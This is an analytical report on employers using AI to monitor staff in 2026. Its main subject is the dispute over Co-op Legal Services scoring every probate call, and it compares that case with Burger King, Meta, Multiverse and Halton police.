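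It is not publicly known whether restaurant staff had a say before the pilot, and there are no reports that Burger King changed the system after the criticism. The company planned to make BK Assistant, the wider platform that includes Patty, available across the US by the end of 2026. The Jerusalem Post gave the target as 7,000 North American locations, 14 times the size of the pilot.

### Meta's collection of training data

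Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, monitored its staff for a different reason, which was to collect data for training AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. In April 2026 the company announced software that would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screen snapshots on US employees' work computers, as Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* described. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative.

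An internal announcement explained that AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with some basic computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Developers can teach models these tasks with recordings of people at work. They need to record a lot of ordinary activity, which a large company's staff produce every day.

Many Meta employees objected to the recordings, although there is no sign that the company used them to score anyone. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Meta was making a fresh round of layoffs at the time, and some employees also feared that they were helping to build AI that would replace them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, had told them, "There is no option to opt out", according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

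A petition against the programme had about 1,500 signatures by early June. Later reports gave totals of more than 1,600 and more than 1,800, probably because the counts dated from different times. On 2 June, six weeks after the announcement, Meta made concessions. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, wrote in a memo that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions (Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026)).

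A pause button works for sensitive tasks that an employee can plan, such as filling in a visa application. It doesn't help much when a colleague unexpectedly messages her about his health, because the software captures the message before she can react. Employees who opposed Meta's programme said the change didn't go far enough and demanded that the company scrap it "entirely, immediately, forever".

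On 22 June Meta paused the whole programme. The immediate cause was an engineer's discovery that people across the company could access the data, which included private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) also links the pause to this exposure. According to the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data and was pausing the programme while it investigated.

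The staff protest won the 30-minute pauses and the exemptions, but Meta kept recording until the security problem emerged. Some coverage of the Co-op dispute attributed Meta's later pause in recording to the staff backlash, which is only partly right. The protest may still have influenced Meta's response, because staff had been warning about sensitive information for weeks and Meta would have found it hard to dismiss the exposure as a minor technical fault.

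Meta's programme was still suspended in mid-September, and the company had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta hadn't explained how it had used the data already collected, or whether any had been used to train a model (Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026)).

The exposure is relevant to call scoring because it was unrelated to how Meta assessed its staff. Any employer that stores many recordings has to control who can open them. A similar fault at a probate firm could let staff with no role in a case read what a widow had said about her husband's debts and her quarrel with his children. Such a fault would expose less if the firm deleted transcripts soon after scoring them.

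### Multiverse's analysis of online lessons

On 28 September, ten days before the Guardian's story about the Co-op, *AI Is Now Rating Teachers at a UK Firm on Filler Words* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that instructors at Multiverse objected to Compass, an AI system that analyses their online lessons. Multiverse, founded by Euan Blair, is England's largest training provider by apprenticeship income. *Masters of the Multiverse net 45% apprenticeship income gain* (Camden, 2026) reported that this income rose by 45% in a year.

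Compass flags pauses, filler words and alleged digressions. Staff said the constant analysis made them anxious, and described "horrendous stress". bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) summarised the dispute and reported that teachers had called the blanket monitoring of online classes "remorseless" and "unnerving". Multiverse replied that Compass provides advice for staff development and doesn't make employment decisions.

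The number of teachers who felt this way is not public, but their complaints are plausible given what Compass looks for. Software can time an eight-second pause precisely, but the timing doesn't show whether the teacher lost her place or was letting her learners think about a question. Filler words are also easy to count, but a lesson with 50 of them may still be clear.

Digressions require more judgment. An apprentice who works in a hospital finance office might ask how a spreadsheet method would apply to her own budget, and the teacher might spend six minutes answering. A model that compares the lesson with the lesson plan might flag all six minutes, though they could be the most useful part of the class for her. As on the invented probate call, a good professional departs from the expected script to meet the other person's needs.

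The company's claim that Compass is for development is hard to assess from outside. Multiverse said on its blog that it hires, trains and evaluates every coach, its word for its teachers, against a "Compass Framework". It didn't say there whether the AI system applies that framework. If it does, a teacher could reasonably expect the system's comments to affect her appraisal. The software makes no decisions, but a manager who has read three months of flags about digressions won't easily disregard them.

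According to the same post, learners consistently rated their coaches above 9 out of 10, so critics might ask what problem the monitoring was supposed to solve. Multiverse could answer that happy learners don't always notice what a lesson left out, but counting pauses and filler words wouldn't reveal missing content either.

Multiverse was also using AI to do part of its coaches' work. It said that Atlas, an AI coach for learners, had cut the share of coaches' time spent on routine support from 41% to 18%. This leaves coaches more time for teaching, which is presumably the aim, but it may also make them worry about losing their jobs to software, as some of the debt collectors studied by Tong and colleagues did.

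It is not public whether Multiverse consulted its teachers before it introduced Compass. By early October there were no reports that it had changed the system.

### Halton's simulated emergency calls

On 9 October 2026, police in Halton, a region of Ontario, Canada, said they were using AI to recruit and train 911 call takers. Software from the American company GovWorx simulates emergency calls so that applicants can practise making decisions, communicating and managing a crisis (The Canadian Press' *Halton police in Ontario uses AI in hiring, training 911 call takers* (2026)). The force says it is the first in Canada to use AI in this way, a claim also reported in Talbot's *Halton police embrace AI in hiring, training 911 call takers* (2026).

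Like the Co-op's staff, these staff speak by phone to people in distress. But the Halton announcement was about practice calls and gave no indication that AI would score real ones.

Unlike live calls, practice calls contain no real caller's secrets, and every applicant can face the same emergency. When a law firm scores live calls, one adviser may do worse than another because she happened to get angrier families. A simulation's designers can also agree in advance on what a good response would be. A law firm could use mock probate calls in the same way, to train advisers and to test whether its scoring model gives good advice high scores. It would still need to check some real calls, since grieving people are less predictable than a script.

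An applicant could lose the job over a poor result, so it matters whether the software does any of the judging. Halton police said that it halved the time they spent evaluating candidates. That could mean it does, but staff could also have saved the time by no longer playing the caller.

### Comparison with the Co-op

| Employer | What it recorded | Stated or reported purpose | Individual scores | Consultation beforehand | Change after objections |
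|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King | Drive-through conversations | Restaurant operations and coaching | No, according to the company | Not public | None reported |
| Meta | Keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and screens | Training AI models | None reported | Not public; no opt-out at first | Pauses and exemptions, then suspension after the data exposure |
| Multiverse | Online lessons | Staff development | Individual flags; use of numerical scores unclear | Not public | None reported |
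| Halton police | Simulated emergency calls | Hiring and training | Force evaluates applicants; AI's part unclear | Not public | No objections reported |
| Co-op Legal Services | Calls with clients | Quality assurance, coaching and partly sales | Yes, on more than 50 points per call | Not public | None reported |

The Co-op's system for scoring individual staff is the most clearly reported of those at these employers, and its recordings contain clients' confidential legal affairs. The comparison with Burger King that is common in the coverage therefore understates what is at stake. But a law firm has a much better reason to check what its staff say than a restaurant has to count how often its staff say thank you.

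Burger King, Multiverse and the Co-op all described their systems as tools for coaching or development. Multiverse's assurance about employment decisions evidently didn't satisfy the teachers who complained. Either they didn't believe it, or they found constant comment on their speech stressful whatever its purpose. The second explanation is credible, given the link between feedback and stress in the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues.

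Meta's case suggests that removing individual scores wouldn't satisfy everyone. Its employees objected to being recorded, the lack of choice and the possible uses of the data. An adviser at a law firm might have the same objections to a system that transcribed all her calls, even if it showed managers only team averages.

Meta was also the only one of these employers reported to have changed its monitoring after staff objected. One advantage its employees had was their number: they gathered well over a thousand signatures, while the Co-op's system covers only dozens of staff. Suspending the programme also had little effect on Meta's everyday business, whereas the Co-op would need another way to check its calls if it suspended its own. Even at Meta, the protest alone won only limited concessions. Staff raised obvious practical problems, such as the capture of passwords, within weeks of the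 announcement. If Meta had asked them before it installed the software, it could have included the pauses and exemptions from the start.

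## The October 2026 dispute over Co-op's call monitoring

Unlike the mass petition at Meta, the complaint about Co-op Legal Services came from one or two people who spoke anonymously to one newspaper. The firm confirmed their central claim, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the monitoring is reasonable and what managers do with the results.

### From August to December

The firm seems to have begun scoring calls in about August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian wrote that the monitoring was "understood" to have started in the last couple of months, a word British newspapers often use for information they trust but don't attribute to anyone. At the time, the government was consulting on how employers should introduce workplace monitoring. The consultation closed on 30 September, eight days before the Guardian's story, so responses submitted by the deadline could not have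 cited the case.

The Co-op's first reply appeared in the Guardian's story on 8 October. It told the newspaper that it did not recognise the criticism and that its probate advisers were highly engaged. It called AI a "key aspect of our quality assurance processes". Companies often say they don't recognise a criticism when they dislike the overall picture but don't want to dispute particular facts, and the Co-op's reported reply doesn't identify any factual mistake.

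On 12 October Rose published a fuller reply from the firm in Legal Futures. Much of it repeated the statement in the Guardian, which had attributed the words to Caoilionn Hurley. Rose attributed them to a spokesman and included extra passages about understanding clients' experiences and meeting the firm's obligations to the SRA. He also reported three new points: the firm had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, staff had not mentioned it negatively in a recent survey, and the firm was confident it met the SRA's requirements.

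Later coverage added little about the firm. Tech Times UK retold the Guardian's story on 19 October. On 3 December Hodge described growing fears that employers were too ready to mine their staff's personal information. By then there were no reports that the firm had changed the system, that an adviser had brought a legal claim over it, or that the ICO or the SRA had opened an investigation.

### What both sides accept

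Rose mentions a whistleblower and one anonymous member of staff. They may be the same person, since both used the word "dystopian". Some retellings made the complaint sound more widespread. The headline of *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* has "workers" calling the system oppressive, and the article says "staff" reported several hours of monitoring a day. Bot Mutiny attributes that claim to one worker.

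One person can still be right about how a system works, and the Co-op's replies support part of the account:

| Claim | Who made it | Co-op's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviews every client conversation | The Guardian and the worker | Confirmed |
| The firm used to check only some calls | The worker | Implied by its own statement |
| The results inform coaching | The Co-op | Its own claim |
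| An OpenAI model marks more than 50 points | The Guardian | Not addressed |
| Managers use the marks to analyse performance | The Guardian | Says AI helps leaders support staff |
| The firm uses the results partly to raise sales | The Guardian | Not addressed |
| The AI makes decisions about staff | Nobody quoted | Denied |
| The system creates distrust | The worker | Says advisers are highly engaged |

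The newspaper probably named the right AI company and described the scoring roughly correctly, because a firm would usually object to serious errors about either, though the Co-op's silence doesn't confirm these details. The claim about sales is less certain, because the same words could describe quite different practices.

### Every word of every call

The worker objected most to the amount of monitoring, describing it as "absolutely every word that you say". Advisers are monitored whenever they talk to clients, which can be several hours a day. There are no reports that the system also records keystrokes, breaks or chat between colleagues, so it seems narrower than Meta's programme, but it still covers most of the day for an adviser who spends that long on the phone.

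The firm replies that reviewing every call makes its service more consistent and its coaching better informed. If one model applies one scorecard to every call, the marking will probably be more uniform than it was with several human reviewers. But more uniform marking benefits clients only if managers use the marks to correct bad advice and the scorecard is sensible, since one that penalised honest advice would make the service worse.

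The claim about coaching is stronger. Suppose one adviser forgets to ask about joint ownership on 20% of her calls and another forgets on 5%. In a sample of ten calls each, the first adviser has an 11% chance of making no such mistake (0.8¹⁰) and the second has a 40% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so a manager could easily coach the wrong person. Over 200 calls each, the expected totals are 40 and 10 mistakes, and even a model that makes some errors should reveal the difference.

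However, the firm's reported statements omit the best argument for checking every call, that doing so can identify individual clients who received bad advice. Efficiency makes it possible to review every call but doesn't show that the firm needs to. If the firm contacts clients after the model finds a serious mistake, saying so would answer the worker's objection much better.

The worker also called the system "the thin end of the wedge", meaning that worse would follow. There is no public evidence that the Co-op plans to extend the monitoring, but the fear is reasonable because a firm that has a percentage for every call can link bonuses or warnings to the scores without buying new software. The firm could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to use the scores for pay or discipline, or by agreeing to consult staff before doing so.

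### Scores in managers' hands

The Guardian reported that managers receive the pass and fail marks and use them to analyse performance. The Co-op describes the AI as a support tool that doesn't make decisions. These accounts are compatible, because managers have to analyse performance to work out who needs coaching, and they can do that while making every decision themselves.

The Co-op's answer still leaves out how much the scores influence the manager. Suppose an adviser takes 200 calls in a month that all deserve exactly 90%, and the model marks each of the 50 points correctly 95% of the time. Through errors alone, about four of those calls will score 78% or lower. To use his time well, a manager may open the lowest-scoring calls first. If he reads only the marks, the adviser will sometimes appear to do much worse than usual, although all her calls were equally good.

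The manager could listen to the recordings and discover the errors, but he would still be hearing only the calls the model selected. Unless he also plays some high-scoring calls, he will miss faults the model did not detect, and may spend every coaching session on one adviser's supposed failures while a colleague with a more serious problem gets no help. A system can therefore influence a manager's decisions by directing his attention, even if it makes no decisions itself.

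According to the statement in Legal Futures, human judgement remains at the heart of every "client relationship". That assurance covers how the firm treats clients, but it doesn't explain how a manager treats an adviser whose average has fallen, whether the scores go into her annual appraisal or whether she can challenge a mark. Those details matter because research on monitoring suggests that staff react much worse to evaluation than to coaching.

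### Sales

The firm reportedly uses the results partly to raise sales, which could matter more to clients than any of the other criticisms. Rose doesn't mention this, and none of the Co-op's reported statements addresses it.

Using calls to improve sales isn't improper in itself. A caller asking about his late father's estate may realise he has no will of his own, and an adviser who mentions the firm's will-writing service may help him. The firm could study how its best advisers explain that service and teach the others to do the same. It could use results for the whole team and wouldn't need to score individual advisers on selling.

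A scorecard that awarded a point for offering a paid appointment would be different, because an adviser could lose marks for honest advice, as in the invented call from the widower. Public reports don't show which approach Co-op takes.

The firm could test whether the scoring has affected advice by having probate specialists review calls from before and after the August change, without knowing which period each call came from. If advisers had told 20% of callers before the change that they could manage without paid help, reviewing about 900 calls from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. The specialists would also need to check whether callers' needs had changed, since a drop might only mean that more people had rung about complicated estates. The review would take several weeks of specialists' time, but it would be much more informative than a general assurance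 about empathy.

### Grieving callers

Many people who ring about probate have recently lost someone, which makes the monitoring harder to accept. Advisers may find it stressful to comfort a stranger while software assesses how they do it, and callers may not expect AI to analyse what they say about a death in the family.

The Co-op answers that AI helps it provide empathy more consistently. This claim has some merit, because a grieving caller may not have the energy to complain about a cold or careless adviser, and a reviewer who hears only a handful of calls will probably miss that call. But language models are unreliable at recognising subtle dismissals of someone's feelings, and advisers may learn to recite sympathetic phrases. More calls could therefore pass for empathy without callers feeling any better treated. The firm could test this by asking clients some weeks later how the call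 had felt and comparing their answers with the scores.

It is also unclear what callers knew about the system. The July 2026 version of Co-op's *Privacy notice* covers the whole group, including legal services. It lists call recordings among the information the group may hold, and assessing customer service among the purposes for using that information. It also says that other organisations process data on the group's behalf. The only use of AI it describes is choosing personalised offers based on people's shopping, so a caller who read it would not learn that an AI model might score the conversation.

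That doesn't prove the firm failed to inform its clients. The notice says individual Co-op businesses may have more specific notices, and the firm may have given callers more information in a recorded message. The scoring also probably began after July. Still, the general notice alone would not have given callers a clear idea of the new system.

### Grievances, the survey and the SRA

The lack of formal complaints is weak evidence in the firm's favour. The system was only about two months old, and an adviser who lodges a grievance puts her name to it and may have to discuss it with the managers who see her scores. Some advisers may prefer to wait and see how managers use the scores, complain informally or look for another job, while others may not mind the system.

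A rough calculation shows why the lack of grievances is hard to interpret. Suppose the firm scores 60 advisers, and each one who dislikes the system has a 2% chance of lodging a formal grievance within two months, independently of the others. If six advisers dislike it, the chance that the firm receives no grievances is 89% (0.98⁶). If 30 dislike it, the chance is still 55% (0.98³⁰). Receiving no grievances is therefore about 1.6 times as likely in the first case, but still more likely than not in the second. If each adviser who disliked the system had a 10% chance of lodging a grievance, the figures would be 53% and 4%, and a lack of grievances would be stronger evidence that few advisers disliked it.

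The same reasoning applies to the whistleblower. If each unhappy adviser has a 2% chance of talking to a newspaper, the chance that at least one does is 11% with six unhappy advisers and 45% with 30. A leak is therefore more likely when discontent is widespread, but one unhappy adviser can cause one. Neither the leak nor the lack of grievances shows what most staff think.

Staff may have had a safer way to complain. In the summary of its modern slavery statement, the Co-operative Group (2026) reported that workers in its operations or supply chains could raise concerns through anonymous whistleblowing services, trade unions or other worker representatives. It is unclear which of these the legal advisers could use, or whether the firm would count an anonymous report as a formal complaint.

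The staff survey is even harder to assess, because its date and questions are not public. If staff completed it before August, they could not have criticised the system, which did not yet exist. If they completed it in September but it had no question about monitoring, only someone who felt strongly enough to write a comment would have mentioned the system. The claim that nobody mentioned the system negatively would also be true if nobody mentioned it at all. The firm may have based its description of advisers as highly engaged on the same survey, since employers often use surveys to measure engagement. If so, the two claims are not independent evidence.

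A short anonymous survey of the advisers whose calls the system scores would be more useful. It could cover whether they understand their marks, have found errors or have changed what they say to clients to get a better score. With only dozens of staff, the firm would need to avoid reporting results for very small teams because those results might identify people.

The firm is confident that it complies with the SRA's rules, but the regulator has not publicly ruled on the system. Compliance also wouldn't address the worker's complaint, because the SRA's rules on supervision and confidentiality mainly protect clients. Data protection and employment law do more to limit how an employer monitors its staff, but the firm mentions neither in its reported defence.

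### The union and the HR profession

John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), told the Guardian that AI can "intensify working lives for no reason". Bot Mutiny quotes him as adding that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers".

The public evidence doesn't show that software manages the Co-op's advisers, though few people would disagree with his second remark as a principle. A better question is who is accountable when a mark is wrong. The system is accountable in practice if an adviser can take the mark to a named person who listens to the call and corrects it, but Chadfield's description fits if her manager says he can't change what the computer produced.

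His claim that AI intensifies work "for no reason" is too strong for this case, since a law firm has good reasons to check the advice it gives. It also goes further than his own union's response to the government's consultation. The CWU accepted that monitoring can bring genuine benefits in areas such as training and quality assurance, but said that positive examples were the exception and that its members' experience had been overwhelmingly negative.

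The CWU wants the law to require employers to consult unions before finalising a decision to buy or deploy monitoring technology. Employers would have to hand over their data protection impact assessment, their equality assessment and details of any automated decisions. At the Co-op, this could have allowed staff representatives to question the scorecard before the model marked any calls. The union also wants workers to have rights in the data that employers collect about them. The firm could fairly easily give an adviser her own marks, but it couldn't simply pass transcripts to a union, because they contain clients' confidential information.

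Chadfield doesn't appear to represent these staff formally. *Trade unions*, a Co-op page for employees, lists the unions that Co-op recognises for collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates for a whole group of workers. It names Usdaw, the shopworkers' union, and Unite, which covers logistics drivers and coffin production, but not the CWU.

Usdaw may cover the advisers. The page lists it as the recognised union for food stores, warehouses, the Support Centre and "FLS", excluding the coffin and masonry factories, but doesn't mention legal services. The exclusion suggests FLS includes the funeral business. Legal services belong to a division called Life Services, so FLS could stand for something like "funeral and life services", but this is a guess. No comment from Usdaw on the dispute was reported.

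Advisers can join a union that their employer doesn't recognise, so the CWU may have members at the firm. Chadfield's remarks are best read as the view of a union with experience of monitoring in the postal, telecoms, technology and financial services industries, not as evidence of how many Co-op advisers object.

Hayfa Mohdzaini was more cautious. She is a senior policy and practice adviser at the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources. She said the office was becoming "more like a factory" because employers could now give feedback in a more structured way. She added that some people clearly had a problem with it, and that it would be interesting to see how much managers had to adjust.

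Researchers were already comparing call centres to assembly lines more than 20 years earlier, but the comparison can now cover a different kind of work. A factory inspector can often measure a part against an exact specification, whereas an adviser on a probate call has to work out what the caller needs before anyone can say what a good answer would be.

### The government's eight principles

The government's draft principles are a fairer test of the system than the way either side described it. They were still under consultation when the firm began scoring calls, so failing to meet one would not in itself break the law. The assessments below use only information that was public by early December 2026.

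| Principle | Public evidence | Mark | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and rationale | The firm gives its aims as consistent service, coaching and compliance, but doesn't address sales | Met for quality and coaching; unknown for sales | The scorecard and any sales targets linked to it |
| Transparency and understanding | At least one worker knew about the monitoring; what the firm told staff is not public | Unknown | The information that advisers received |
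| Worker engagement and voice | No public account of a trial or consultation | Unknown | The dates of any consultation and the changes it led to |
| Fairness and equality | No published checks for bias | Unknown | Error rates for different groups of advisers |
| Necessity, proportionality and privacy | The firm reviews every call; any alternatives it considered are not public | Unknown | The data protection impact assessment |
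| Human oversight and accountability | The firm says the AI doesn't make decisions, but hasn't described how people review its marks | Unknown | The appeal process and the number of marks corrected |
| Dignity and wellbeing | The firm cites a staff survey, with no details about monitoring | Unknown | Questions to advisers about stress and autonomy |
| Accuracy, reliability and review | No published accuracy figures or review date | Unknown | A comparison with human marking of the same calls |

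None of the principles is rated a clear "not met", but this is only weak evidence that the Co-op follows them, because they mostly concern what an employer does internally. A firm that consulted its staff carefully and tested the model every week would receive almost the same marks as one that did neither, if both published as little as the Co-op has. The law didn't require the Co-op to publish these details, and it may have good answers to many of the questions.

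The mark for purpose depends partly on how specific an employer has to be. The UK government says that an employer using driver-facing cameras, for example, should explain whether the main aim is to improve road safety, cut insurance costs or monitor performance. By that standard, the Co-op's general aims of quality and coaching are clear enough, but it would also need to explain any use of the monitoring for sales. A member of staff who thinks the firm is checking for bad advice may feel misled if her manager starts asking why she sold so few appointments.

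The firm did not say whether it had consulted advisers about the scorecard, which is weak evidence that it had not. If it had tested the scorecard with them and changed it in response to their comments, it would have had an obvious reason to tell Legal Futures. Its reply instead cited a survey and a lack of complaints, which could at best show how staff reacted after the system was introduced. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations, recommends that employers consult staff before making a final decision.

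More charitably, the scoring may itself have been a trial. The Guardian reported that it affected dozens of staff, who may have been only some of those who speak to clients. In the government's example, the employer tries a system with one group, asks for feedback and adjusts the thresholds before extending it. The Co-op could still do that, but the feedback would be more useful if low scores had no consequences for staff during the trial.

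The principle on human oversight would be the easiest for the firm to clarify. In the government's example, a manager reviews the context before acting on a sign of poor performance, and the worker has a clear way to appeal. The Co-op could describe its process without revealing confidential client information. It could also publish how many marks advisers challenged and how many it corrected. A count of zero would need some explanation, because advisers may not know they can appeal, or may not have time to check 50 marks on every call.
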